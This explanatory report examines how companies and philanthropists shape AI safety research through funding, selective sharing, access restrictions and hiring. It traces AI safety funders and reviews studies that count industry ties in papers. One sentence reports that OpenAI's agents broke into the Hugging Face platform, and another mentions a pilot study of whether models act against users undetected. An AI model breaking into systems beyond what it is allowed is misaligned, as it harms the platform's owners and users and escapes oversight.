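Research on a different question can also help a company, even when every finding is correct. Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise and weight, and tobacco companies supported work on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses a simple probability model to show why such research can sway a perfectly rational reader.

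In one example, a reader starts out thinking it 60 percent likely that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40 percent likely that inactivity does. Learning that obesity has risen raises these probabilities to 77 and 52 percent. Good research then confirms that inactivity is a cause. The probability for sugary drinks falls to 63 percent, because inactivity now explains some of the rise in obesity.

That fall in suspicion is in itself the correct response to a true finding. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company supplies a great deal of research on the other cause and little on its own product. This is plausible, but their calculation doesn't include the imbalance. It shows how accurate research can lower suspicion of a product, but not that the reader ends up with a false belief.

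Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated studies of labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. Such studies direct attention to users rather than the design of the platform. AI companies do relatively little research on problems that appear after a model's release, possibly for a similar reason and possibly for a more innocent one.

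### Sharing results selectively

A company can promote favourable results that a field already produces instead of funding research itself. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the effect of this tactic.

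In their model, scientists compare a familiar option A, which works half the time, with a new option B, which works slightly more often (0.5 + ε). They share results with each other and gradually become convinced that B is better. Policymakers, who do no research, start out sceptical of B and each listen to a fixed number of scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A sees every result, all of them genuine, and forwards only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded.

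Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, which for a single study here comes to:

new odds on B = old odds on B × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)

Suppose twenty scientists each run a ten-trial study of B in every round, and B works 55 percent of the time. The fraction in the formula is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of +1, so a policymaker who listens to ten scientists receives an average total of +10 per round. But about 26 percent of studies this small will have more failures than successes by chance. That is roughly five of the twenty, with an average margin of −3 and a total of about −16.

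The policymaker's total is therefore about −6, and the odds on B fall by roughly 70 percent. A policymaker who began with 25 percent confidence in B would have about 9 percent after one average round. The same round would make the scientists more confident that B is better. The policymaker would need to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth.

Part of this comes from counting the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the simulation without double counting and found a weaker form of the same pattern. Without double counting, listening to 9 scientists would be enough in the example above.

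In many of their simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the right answer while the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Larger studies were a good defence because fewer of them would favour the wrong answer. In the example, about 13 percent would do so with 100 trials instead of ten, and fewer than 0.1 percent with 1,000 trials. Employing more scientists did not generally help policymakers who kept listening to the same number of them, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more results that favoured the wrong answer by chance.

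Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist fund its own honest studies and publish only the convenient ones. It did best by making each study as small as possible. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish, but a thousand single-trial studies would include about 450 in which B failed. Sharing other people's results was cheaper and often more effective than funding studies.

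The model assumes that policymakers treat whatever reaches them as a fair sample and never wonder why one source sends only bad news about B. A review that collected every study would defeat the propagandist. The mechanism also depends on chance variation between studies of the same thing, so the model is less useful for the many AI safety disputes about whether a test measures the right thing.

Companies can review and change their own scientists' papers before publication. According to *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025), an advocacy article that draws on Reuters reporting from 2021, Google required legal, policy and public relations staff to review papers on "sensitive topics". Reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light. This goes further than selective sharing because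 it changes what a paper says, and readers of the published version would have no way of noticing.

### Access as a form of funding

A scientist who wanted to study smoking in 1954 could buy cigarettes and recruit smokers without asking a tobacco company. Much AI research needs permission from AI companies, which own the leading models, much of the computing power needed to study them, and the records of how people use them. That permission can support a researcher's work as a grant does. In the worked example, a company could produce the same fall from 50 to 35 percent without paying anyone, by giving researchers who use the 20 percent method enough access to run three times as many studies.

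The support that companies offer outside researchers varies widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gives safety researchers $1,000 or more in credits for using its models. Anthropic also gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same level of access as an employee. Such access may be worth far more to a career than credits, but unlike credits it has no obvious dollar value to declare, and it will not show up in a search of grants or tax filings.

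Access usually has conditions as well. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one company told the institute that it capped the number of queries in tests before a model's release, and that no outside evaluator had had continuous access for more than five weeks. However, the company also switched off its safety filters for the evaluators and did not log their work.

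The conditions a company places on access to its data can limit what researchers are able to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta gives four laboratories data on teenage users but does not let them request the specific content those users saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The laboratories cannot check that result, however good their methods are.

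In a similar dispute in December 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, said that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot study of whether its models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. The restrictions could prevent a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. A company may have good security reasons to limit access, but an inconclusive study is also convenient for it.

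*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that, because of companies' terms of service, some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they work without permission. It also reports that the companies' own access programmes do not adequately replace independent research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme run through an independent intermediary, so that the company would not choose the researchers.

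The companies do not fully control access to models. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of leading models by July 2025, and anyone with enough computing power can study those without asking permission, although the weights do not include records of how people use the models. Governments can also restrict access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a refusal may not be the developer's decision.

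### Hiring critics away

Suppose that instead of giving grants, the company in the worked example hires five of the ten researchers who use the 80 percent method, and those five stop publishing. Six of the remaining 15 studies, or 40 percent, would report harm. Readers would have little chance of noticing the change, because the missing papers were never written.

Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. The people who leave may well make the models safer by working inside the companies, and many continue to publish. But scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so outsiders lose access to some of what those scientists know. High salaries and better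 equipment would draw people away even if no company wanted to silence anyone, so no one can infer a company's motive from hiring figures alone.

### What the money adds

Defenders of industry funding argue that it pays for knowledge that would not otherwise exist. The worked example partly supports them. The company's money raised the number of studies reporting harm from 10 to 14, though their share fell. A careful reader who knew how often each method misses the harm would learn more from the 40 studies than from the original 20. The damage comes from readers who count papers and from newcomers who choose their methods by what is productive.

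Funding would not skew the evidence if it ignored researchers' methods. If the company tripled everyone's output, 30 of 60 studies would report harm, and the field would simply have three times the evidence. In Holman and Bruner's model, the company instead funds only researchers whose methods favour its drug. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist's own studies are as good as anyone's and would lead policymakers towards the truth if the propagandist published them all.

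Both models also assume that other people are already studying the question. The virology test that the AI Safety Fund helped pay for may have had few independent rivals that company money could crowd out. Such a grant adds knowledge unless it draws researchers away from more important work, and neither model measures that effect.

### Telling the routes apart

Each route should leave a different pattern in public records, although a company may use several at once.

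| Route | Pattern to look for | Innocent cause of a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Grantees' methods and conclusions were the same before the grant; their output rises afterwards; funded and unfunded studies agree once the method is the same | The funder chose the most capable applicants, who happened to share a method |
| Steering topics | Papers shift towards some questions after the money arrives, while the answers to any one question stay the same | A new danger or technique drew everyone's interest |
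| Sharing selectively | The full set of studies is mixed, but the company's submissions and press releases cite one side | Staff know their own field's papers best |
| Controlling access | Results differ between teams with and without permission; output changes abruptly when access opens or closes | Teams with better access can detect things that others cannot |
| Hiring critics away | Independent work on a subject drops after particular people leave, and their later papers carry a company affiliation or stop | People moved for pay or equipment and changed subject |

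Most of these comparisons require dates. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that company support went mostly to a small group of scientists and that industry ties were more common in some topics than others. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed those scientists' priorities or had picked scientists whose priorities already suited them. To distinguish the two, an investigator needs to know what each scientist was working on before the first grant or offer of access.

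## Tracing who pays for AI safety work

To compare a researcher's work before and after a grant, an investigator needs the grant's date and the funder's name. Public records often supply both for AI safety groups. But some records appear almost two years late, and the largest totals cited combine what donors have spent with what they may spend in the future.

### Where the records are

An investigator should first note an organisation's legal name, tax number and financial year, because names change. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a search for only the new name will miss most of its history. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles donors, co-founder Cari Tuna also formed a separate non-profit, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024.

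The search can then move from the organisation's own account of its funding to records that it does not control.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Usual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports and funding pages | Main donors, sometimes with amounts | Anonymous donors; the terms of each grant | Several months to a year |
| Form 990, the yearly return of American tax-exempt bodies | Income, senior salaries, larger grants to other organisations | Most donors' names | 5 to 11 months after the year ends, plus time to publish |
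| Funders' grant databases | Recipient, amount, purpose and date | Grants the funder keeps private; often, whether it has paid yet | Weeks to many months |
| Lobbying and transparency registers | Who lobbied, on what subject and at what cost | Informal advice; often, the money behind the client | About three weeks after each quarter in the US; yearly in the EU |
| Company announcements | Gifts that the company wants people to know about | Quiet contracts, free access to models | None |
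| Staff histories | Former employers, board seats, fellowships | Shares that people kept when they left a company | Until someone updates a profile |
| Share ownership filings | Large holders and senior insiders of listed companies | Most stakes in private companies; ordinary employees' shares | Days for insiders, 45 days after each quarter for large investment managers |

The biggest gap in the public record is donors' names, which an American charity can remove from the public copy of its Form 990. Private foundations disclose more on their version, Form 990-PF, which names the recipients of their grants, separates grants already paid from those approved for later payment, and reports their investments. An investigator can therefore trace part of a charity's income by searching the returns of foundations likely to have funded it.

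Tracing fails when money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity's tax return names the recipient but not the account holder. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic works with Daffy, which provides such accounts, so some gifts from Anthropic's staff may look like gifts from Daffy. Campaign groups registered as 501(c)(4)s, a tax category, can also keep their donors private. Super PACs, which spend on elections, must name their donors. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that the named donor may itself be a 501(c)(4).

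Reporting delays matter in a field growing this fast. A foundation that paid a grant in January 2026 reports it on a return due in May 2027, and can extend that deadline to November 2027. A funding map made from tax returns in late 2026 mostly describes grants from 2024 and earlier.

Announcements supply missing funding information, but they make it easy to count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research group, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the group's supporters. Adding FAR.AI's figure to those in the funders' own announcements would count these commitments twice. The Georgetown centre also started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, so some of the money it passes on may already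 be in the total.

### Whose money it is

Reports on "Anthropic-linked" funding often put several kinds of funding under one label. Company money comes out of a developer's own accounts or stock. Shareholder money belongs to founders, employees, investors or a foundation that owns shares, and they can give it to groups the company dislikes. A funder may also own no shares and merely know people who work at the company.

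The direct company grants that outsiders can document are fairly small. The AI Safety Fund's roughly $10 million comes partly from philanthropists, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one round of projects was chosen from more than 100 proposals. Anthropic's largest documented gift in this area was $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that can keep its funders anonymous and backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to Digital Journal.

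That may change soon. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. The fund would hold far more company money than the AI Safety Fund, although it need not spend much of it on safety.

The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is shareholder money, as was the $1 million that chief executive Dario Amodei gave to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with its own stock, so an investigator should split each matched gift and count the company's part as company money.

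Employees do not always share their employer's politics. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that political donations by OpenAI staff lined up with the position of the company's main competitor. Where a donor works is therefore weak evidence that the employer directed the donation.

Personal connections need not involve money. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* page records that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, stays out of GiveWell board decisions about two people who help choose some of Anthropic's directors. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used to run it, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Readers of a study that Open Philanthropy funded might well want to know about his ties to Anthropic, which no grant database would reveal, but those ties don't make the grant Anthropic's money.

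### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving grew out of the philanthropy of Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, and the couple have given more than $5 billion through it. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard. These sums overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

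Most of Coefficient's giving has gone to causes other than AI. In July 2026 it raised its GiveWell commitment to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for charities that save lives cheaply, and its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes the purpose as finding highly cost-effective programmes, so this money should not be counted in any total of AI funding.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI technical safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, so about a third went to AI that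 year. The share would be about half in 2026 if total giving reaches the expected $2 billion.

These figures are commitments, so a three-year grant agreed in August 2026 counts in full in the 2026 figure even if the recipient gets a third of the money each year. Definitions also vary between sources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient had given over $580 million to AI safety by the time it changed its name. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, which would leave about $61 million for all earlier years, even though a single grant to OpenAI in 2017 was worth $30 million. The two counts probably use different categories or end at different dates, so an investigator shouldn't combine them into one series.

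Philanthropists have paid to build organisations that companies now rely on. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the break-in. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

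### When a budget depends on a share price

Coefficient's early money came from Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, also builds AI models, so it is worth checking how much of Moskovitz's fortune remains in Meta shares. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but did not name the non-profit.

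The transfer deals with one conflict and leaves another. The couple no longer gain when the shares rise, but the non-profit that holds them does, and so may anyone it funds. How much a recipient depends on the share price comes down to a simple product:

loss of income = share of the recipient's income from the funder × share of the funder's assets in the company × fall in the share price

Suppose a research group gets 60 percent of its income from a foundation with half its assets in one AI company. If the company's shares lose half their value, the foundation loses a quarter of its assets. If it then cuts its grants by a quarter, the group loses 15 percent of its income. A foundation could avoid the cut by spending from reserves, but one that had already promised its expected gains to grantees might cut more deeply.

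Expected gains can affect spending before anyone sells a share. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI companies' listings could create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors who spent 10 percent of that a year would give away $37 billion annually, or half as much if valuations halved. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

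Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". She distinguishes this from companies paying for scrutiny out of their own budgets. Her argument is sound for money that has yet to arrive, but it overstates the link for the grants that fund today's evaluators, because Redwood received its $36 million a year before Anthropic listed. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of their promised giving can't have paid for anything yet.

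In a much stronger claim on X, Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, over half its portfolio, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, depends on Good Ventures financially and so is "on Anthropic's payroll". None of this is established. Good Ventures could be the unnamed non-profit, and its Form 990-PF for 2025 should help to settle that, since the form lists investments. If Good Ventures does hold the shares, an investigator would still have to trace its money to METR and compare the amount with METR's total income. Even if METR did depend on that money, "payroll" would be the wrong word, because the money would come from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares rather than from Anthropic.

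Coefficient Giving's published rules cover its staff, so outsiders can't use them to find out what its donors own. The rules forbid team members to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the organisation required staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. These are sensible safeguards against favouritism by employees.

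The direction of a conflict of interest also depends on which company is being investigated. A funder with Anthropic shares has a financial reason to want gentle reports about Anthropic and, if anything, harsh ones about OpenAI, the company Redwood investigated. Berger, when asked about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", denied it and said Coefficient's issue areas overlap considerably with those of the OpenAI Foundation.

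### Counting to $2.88 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture, has spent years documenting groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. In October 2026 she published a map of their funding, with a total of about $2.88 billion. The total combines past grants, transfers of capital, recommendations to donors and projected commitments. Each figure is real, but only the past grants are clearly money already paid for work.

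Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals show how much one item can matter. Two summaries of public data had given totals of $500 million and $883 million. In a post preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Fortune (2025) later reported her total as more than $1 billion and noted that Open Philanthropy had pushed back.

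The $665 million came mostly from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The gift belongs in a count of what donors have given, but it counts as spending by safety groups only once the institute spends it. Adding the gift to the grants later made from it counts the same dollars twice.

Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 is the largest public example of a projected commitment. The table illustrates the size of the effect on the map's total, on the assumption that the total includes both figures at full value. A proper recount would go through the map line by line.

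| What counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the map | | $2.88 billion |
| Leave out the 2026 projection | 2.88 − 1.00 | about $1.88 billion |
| Also leave out capital given to the Future of Life Institute | 1.88 − 0.67 | about $1.2 billion |

On these assumptions, less than half of the total remains. That figure would then have to include any part of the 2026 commitments that Coefficient had paid by October and any of Buterin's gift that the institute had spent on this work, and exclude money such as unpaid instalments of older grants. Recommendations need the most care because a donor may ignore one, and if the donor follows it, both the adviser and the donor may report the same grant. Coefficient has advised outside donors on more than $300 million of giving, mostly to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

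Grants can be taken back even after they are paid. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy estate clawed back grants from the FTX Future Fund, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A careful count of funding would subtract the grants that were clawed back.

Weiss-Blatt's total is still useful as an estimate of what these donors have given or might give. Critics misuse it when they cite it as money already spent on frightening the public, and defenders are also wrong to dismiss the whole map because some of the money has not been given yet. About $1.2 billion would be a large sum for a field that spent roughly $9 million in 2017.

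Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by a conservative advocacy group, is a more extreme case. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a newspaper account that splits the total into $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged, which means about 86 percent is pledges. The same account puts donations to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organisations at more than $611 million, or about 1.4 percent of the total. Pixel Envy calls the presentation deceptive, and these figures support that criticism.

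### The claims about Anthropic's allies

Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back groups that warn about AI, including the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms. The Washington Examiner published the investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, on September 17, 2026. Bass had made a similar accusation three days earlier.

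"Allies" could mean Anthropic itself, its shareholders or their friends, so no one can test the claim without a donor's name. One Tarbell donor on record is the Future of Life Institute. An earlier Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, noted that NBC disclosed the institute's partial funding of Tarbell when it published a fellow's work.

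Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, but the word "ally" fits the institute poorly. In November 2026 its chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group that warns about AI, also signed, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Bull Moose Project had named both the center and the Future of Life Institute as parts of the donors' machine. A sceptic could answer that the statement came two months after the Examiner's article, when these groups had a reason to distance themselves from Anthropic. Still, groups that depended on the company's success would be taking a risk by attacking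 it in the week that it sold shares to the public.

In response to the earlier article, Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that the organization "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology.

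If this is accurate, donors do not control what fellows write. Their funding may still affect which subjects newsrooms cover, since a newsroom with a free AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI, whatever the reporter concludes. To test for this, an investigator could compare the subjects a newsroom covered before, during and after a fellowship with those covered by similar newsrooms that had no fellow.

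One piece of Tarbell's output counts against the idea that it simply serves Anthropic. Transformer, a publication that describes itself as an editorially independent project of the centre, ran the article calling on AI safety campaign groups to reveal their donors. The groups it discussed included Public First Action, which took $20 million from Anthropic.

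## Counting industry ties in published papers

Grant records show whom a donor paid. A bibliometric study instead starts with a large set of papers and looks for company ties among the people behind them, so it can cover a whole field. Published figures for these ties in research on AI and social media range from about 10 percent to 84 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

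### How to run a count

The work has five steps:

1. Fix the set of papers by venue, date and search terms before looking at anyone's funding, so that nobody can add a paper because its authors look suspicious.
2. Define a tie and decide how old it may be.
3. Match authors, employers and funders to a list of companies.
4. Check the matches by hand, since two scientists may share a name.
5. Estimate how many ties the search missed.

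The narrowest definition of a tie counts only company money that the paper acknowledges. A checklist completed for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses one of the broadest definitions. It covers research funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for any company with an interest in language models. A disclosable tie falls between these extremes and means funding, employment or collaboration that links a researcher to a company and is recent enough for a journal's rules to require a declaration.

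Matching funder names to companies is difficult. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, started with 78,333 funder names. They read the 4,206 most frequent ones and found 382 that belonged to companies, or 216 after merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". They then used software to search the remaining names for those 216 and found 2,754 more entries. This method would miss a start-up that had funded only three papers, unless its name resembled one of the 216.

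Small companies matter in AI policy, and a search for only the names of the largest AI companies can miss ties to them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* identified five authors with undisclosed industry ties. Such a search would have caught the one from Meta but missed the co-founders of firms such as World Labs and Together.ai.

### The social media study

The best model for such a count is a study of social media research, a neighbouring field, that Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues published in January 2026. It covered 295 papers in leading journals, written by 1,210 authors. The team searched public data for past funding, joint papers with company staff, and employment, and confirmed every tie by hand.

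They found disclosable ties in 49 percent of the papers (about 145), but only 20 percent (59) disclosed any. The difference is the "nearly one-third" figure in the *Science* report quoted in UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

The study used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly companies spread their support. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It was 0.919, the value a group of 1,210 people would have if 98 of them shared all the support equally and the other 1,112 had none. Half the papers could still have ties because the well-connected scientists wrote many papers, often with colleagues who had no ties.

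Papers with industry ties also received more attention from other academics, policymakers, journalists and social media users. That is relevant to whether anyone relied on the work, but it doesn't show that the ties caused the attention. Companies may approach scientists who are already prominent, and Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the ties or the prominence came first.

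The researchers declared their own connections. One had been senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received no money from it. Two of them belong to a university centre that has had funding and computing credits from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, so a strict enough definition would put their own paper among those with ties. They did not release their data because they could not hide the identities of the people in it, so outsiders can't recheck the matches.

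### From half the papers to four-fifths

Editors and reviewers also shape a paper. An academic editor chooses the reviewers, who can ask for changes or recommend rejection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues estimate that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers.

Most journals keep reviewers' names secret, so part of this figure has to be a projection. A simple version starts from the 194 papers in which somebody already had an identified tie. That leaves 101. Suppose each of those had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 29.9 percent chance of having a tie, which is the rate the study found for reviewers:

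chance that neither reviewer has a tie = (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 0.49

papers with no tie = 101 × 0.49 ≈ 50

share of papers touched = (295 − 50) ÷ 295 ≈ 83 percent

The published estimate implies 59 untouched papers instead of 50. Some of the gap may be rounding, since a summary might round 17 percent to "one in five." The gap may also arise because the simple version wrongly treats every unknown reviewer as a random draw.

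Editors look for reviewers who know the subject, so reviewers with ties probably turn up more often on papers whose authors also have ties, which are already counted among the 194. If 23.6 percent of the reviewers on the other 101 papers had ties, instead of 29.9 percent, the projected figure would fall from 83 to 80 percent. Some journals also publish their reviewers' names. If about 18 of the 101 papers had named reviewers without ties, those papers would drop out of the projection and the figure would again be 80 percent. Either adjustment is plausible, and both lower the figure, so 83 percent is better read as an upper limit given these inputs than as a correction to the published estimate.

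"Touched" is also a broad term. A study counts toward the 80 percent if just one of its reviewers recently wrote a paper with a Facebook employee, even if the review was harsh and fair. The figure measures how many papers someone with a tie had a chance to affect.

### Correcting for missed ties

Every number above is based only on ties that left a public trace. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues list the ties that leave none: unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats, consulting, unpublished collaborations, and jobs that produced no papers. They found that public data revealed only 14 percent of the years in which editors had received industry funding.

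If a search produces no false matches, the correction is a division:

true share = observed share ÷ sensitivity

Where some matches are false, the false-positive rate (the share of people or papers without ties that the search wrongly flags) comes off both parts:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a search flags 49 percent of papers and finds 70 percent of those with industry ties. The true share with ties is then 70 percent if the search flags no papers without ties, or about 68 percent if it wrongly flags 5 percent of them.

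It is tempting to put the 14 percent into this formula. Dividing 49 by 0.14 gives 350 percent, which is impossible. The mistake is to mix units, because 14 percent is the chance of finding one funded year of one editor, whereas a paper counts as tied if the search finds any qualifying year of any author. If each funded year independently had a 14 percent chance of showing up, the chance of finding at least one would rise quickly:

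| Funded years | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 78% |

Papers written jointly with company staff are also much easier to find than company funding, because they are public. Sensitivity for whole papers must therefore be well above 14 percent, but nobody knows the exact figure, and 49 percent is best treated as a minimum.

The table also suggests that a search like this finds long relationships but misses short ones, so it will tend to make support look more concentrated than it is. Some of the 1,112 imaginary authors with no recorded support may have had one small grant that the search missed. I would still expect heavy concentration after a correction, but not necessarily a Gini of 0.919.

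### Three measures of AI research

Gnewuch and Ruas recorded the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences in five subfields of AI, including computer vision and language processing. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about 51 percent, and the rest listed no funding. The company share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest one possible reason for the fall, which is that companies had begun to skip conferences and publish on their own websites. The data end in 2022, so they cover almost nothing after the release of ChatGPT.

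*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* identified industry ties from the employers that authors list under their names. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and the share peaked at 36 percent in 2022. Company authors alone wrote 2.68 percent of the papers, so most papers with a company author were joint work. The researchers dropped another 3,687 papers whose affiliations were missing or garbled, but this had a limited effect on the overall share, which would be 26 percent if none of those papers had a company author and 32 percent if all of them did.

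Both studies cover two conferences, ACL and EMNLP, so their methods can be compared on much the same material. Acknowledgements show company funding for about 11 percent of the papers there, while affiliations show a company author on 32 percent of ACL papers and 35 percent of EMNLP papers. The studies cover different periods, but the main reason for the threefold gap is probably that employees don't list their salary as funding. A Google scientist who writes a paper with a university team will appear in the affiliations but often not in the acknowledgements.

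Career histories give much higher figures. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the histories of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to fourteen technology companies. They counted doctoral fellowships, internships and consulting as well as grants, and set no time limit, so a professor who spent one summer at IBM as a student would still count decades later.

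The paper reports that 84 percent of professors had some financial tie, but this is 125 of the 148 whose histories could be established. Another 119 could not be classified. Among all 267 professors, the share is between 47 percent, if none of the unclassified professors had a tie, and 91 percent, if all of them did. For direct company funding of a professor's research, the reported figure is 52 percent and the range is 29 to 73 percent. The true shares may well be below the reported figures, because professors with awards have more reason to post a detailed CV.

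| Evidence | What the researchers counted | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements | AI conference papers that thank a company for funding | 10% |
| Affiliations | Language-processing papers with a company author | 28% |
| Recent ties of any author | Social media papers with a disclosable tie | 49% |
| Career histories, grants only | Professors who ever had company research funding | 29–73% |
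| Career histories, all ties | Professors who ever had company money or a company job | 47–91% |

These figures don't contradict each other. A professor who received a company grant in 2015 counts in the bottom two rows permanently, but the professor's 2022 paper counts in the top row only if that grant paid for it.

Counting papers instead of people also changes the result. If 10 percent of authors have industry ties and teams form at random, 34 percent of four-author papers will include someone with a tie, and 57 percent of eight-author papers will. The share of papers with industry ties can therefore rise just because teams have grown.

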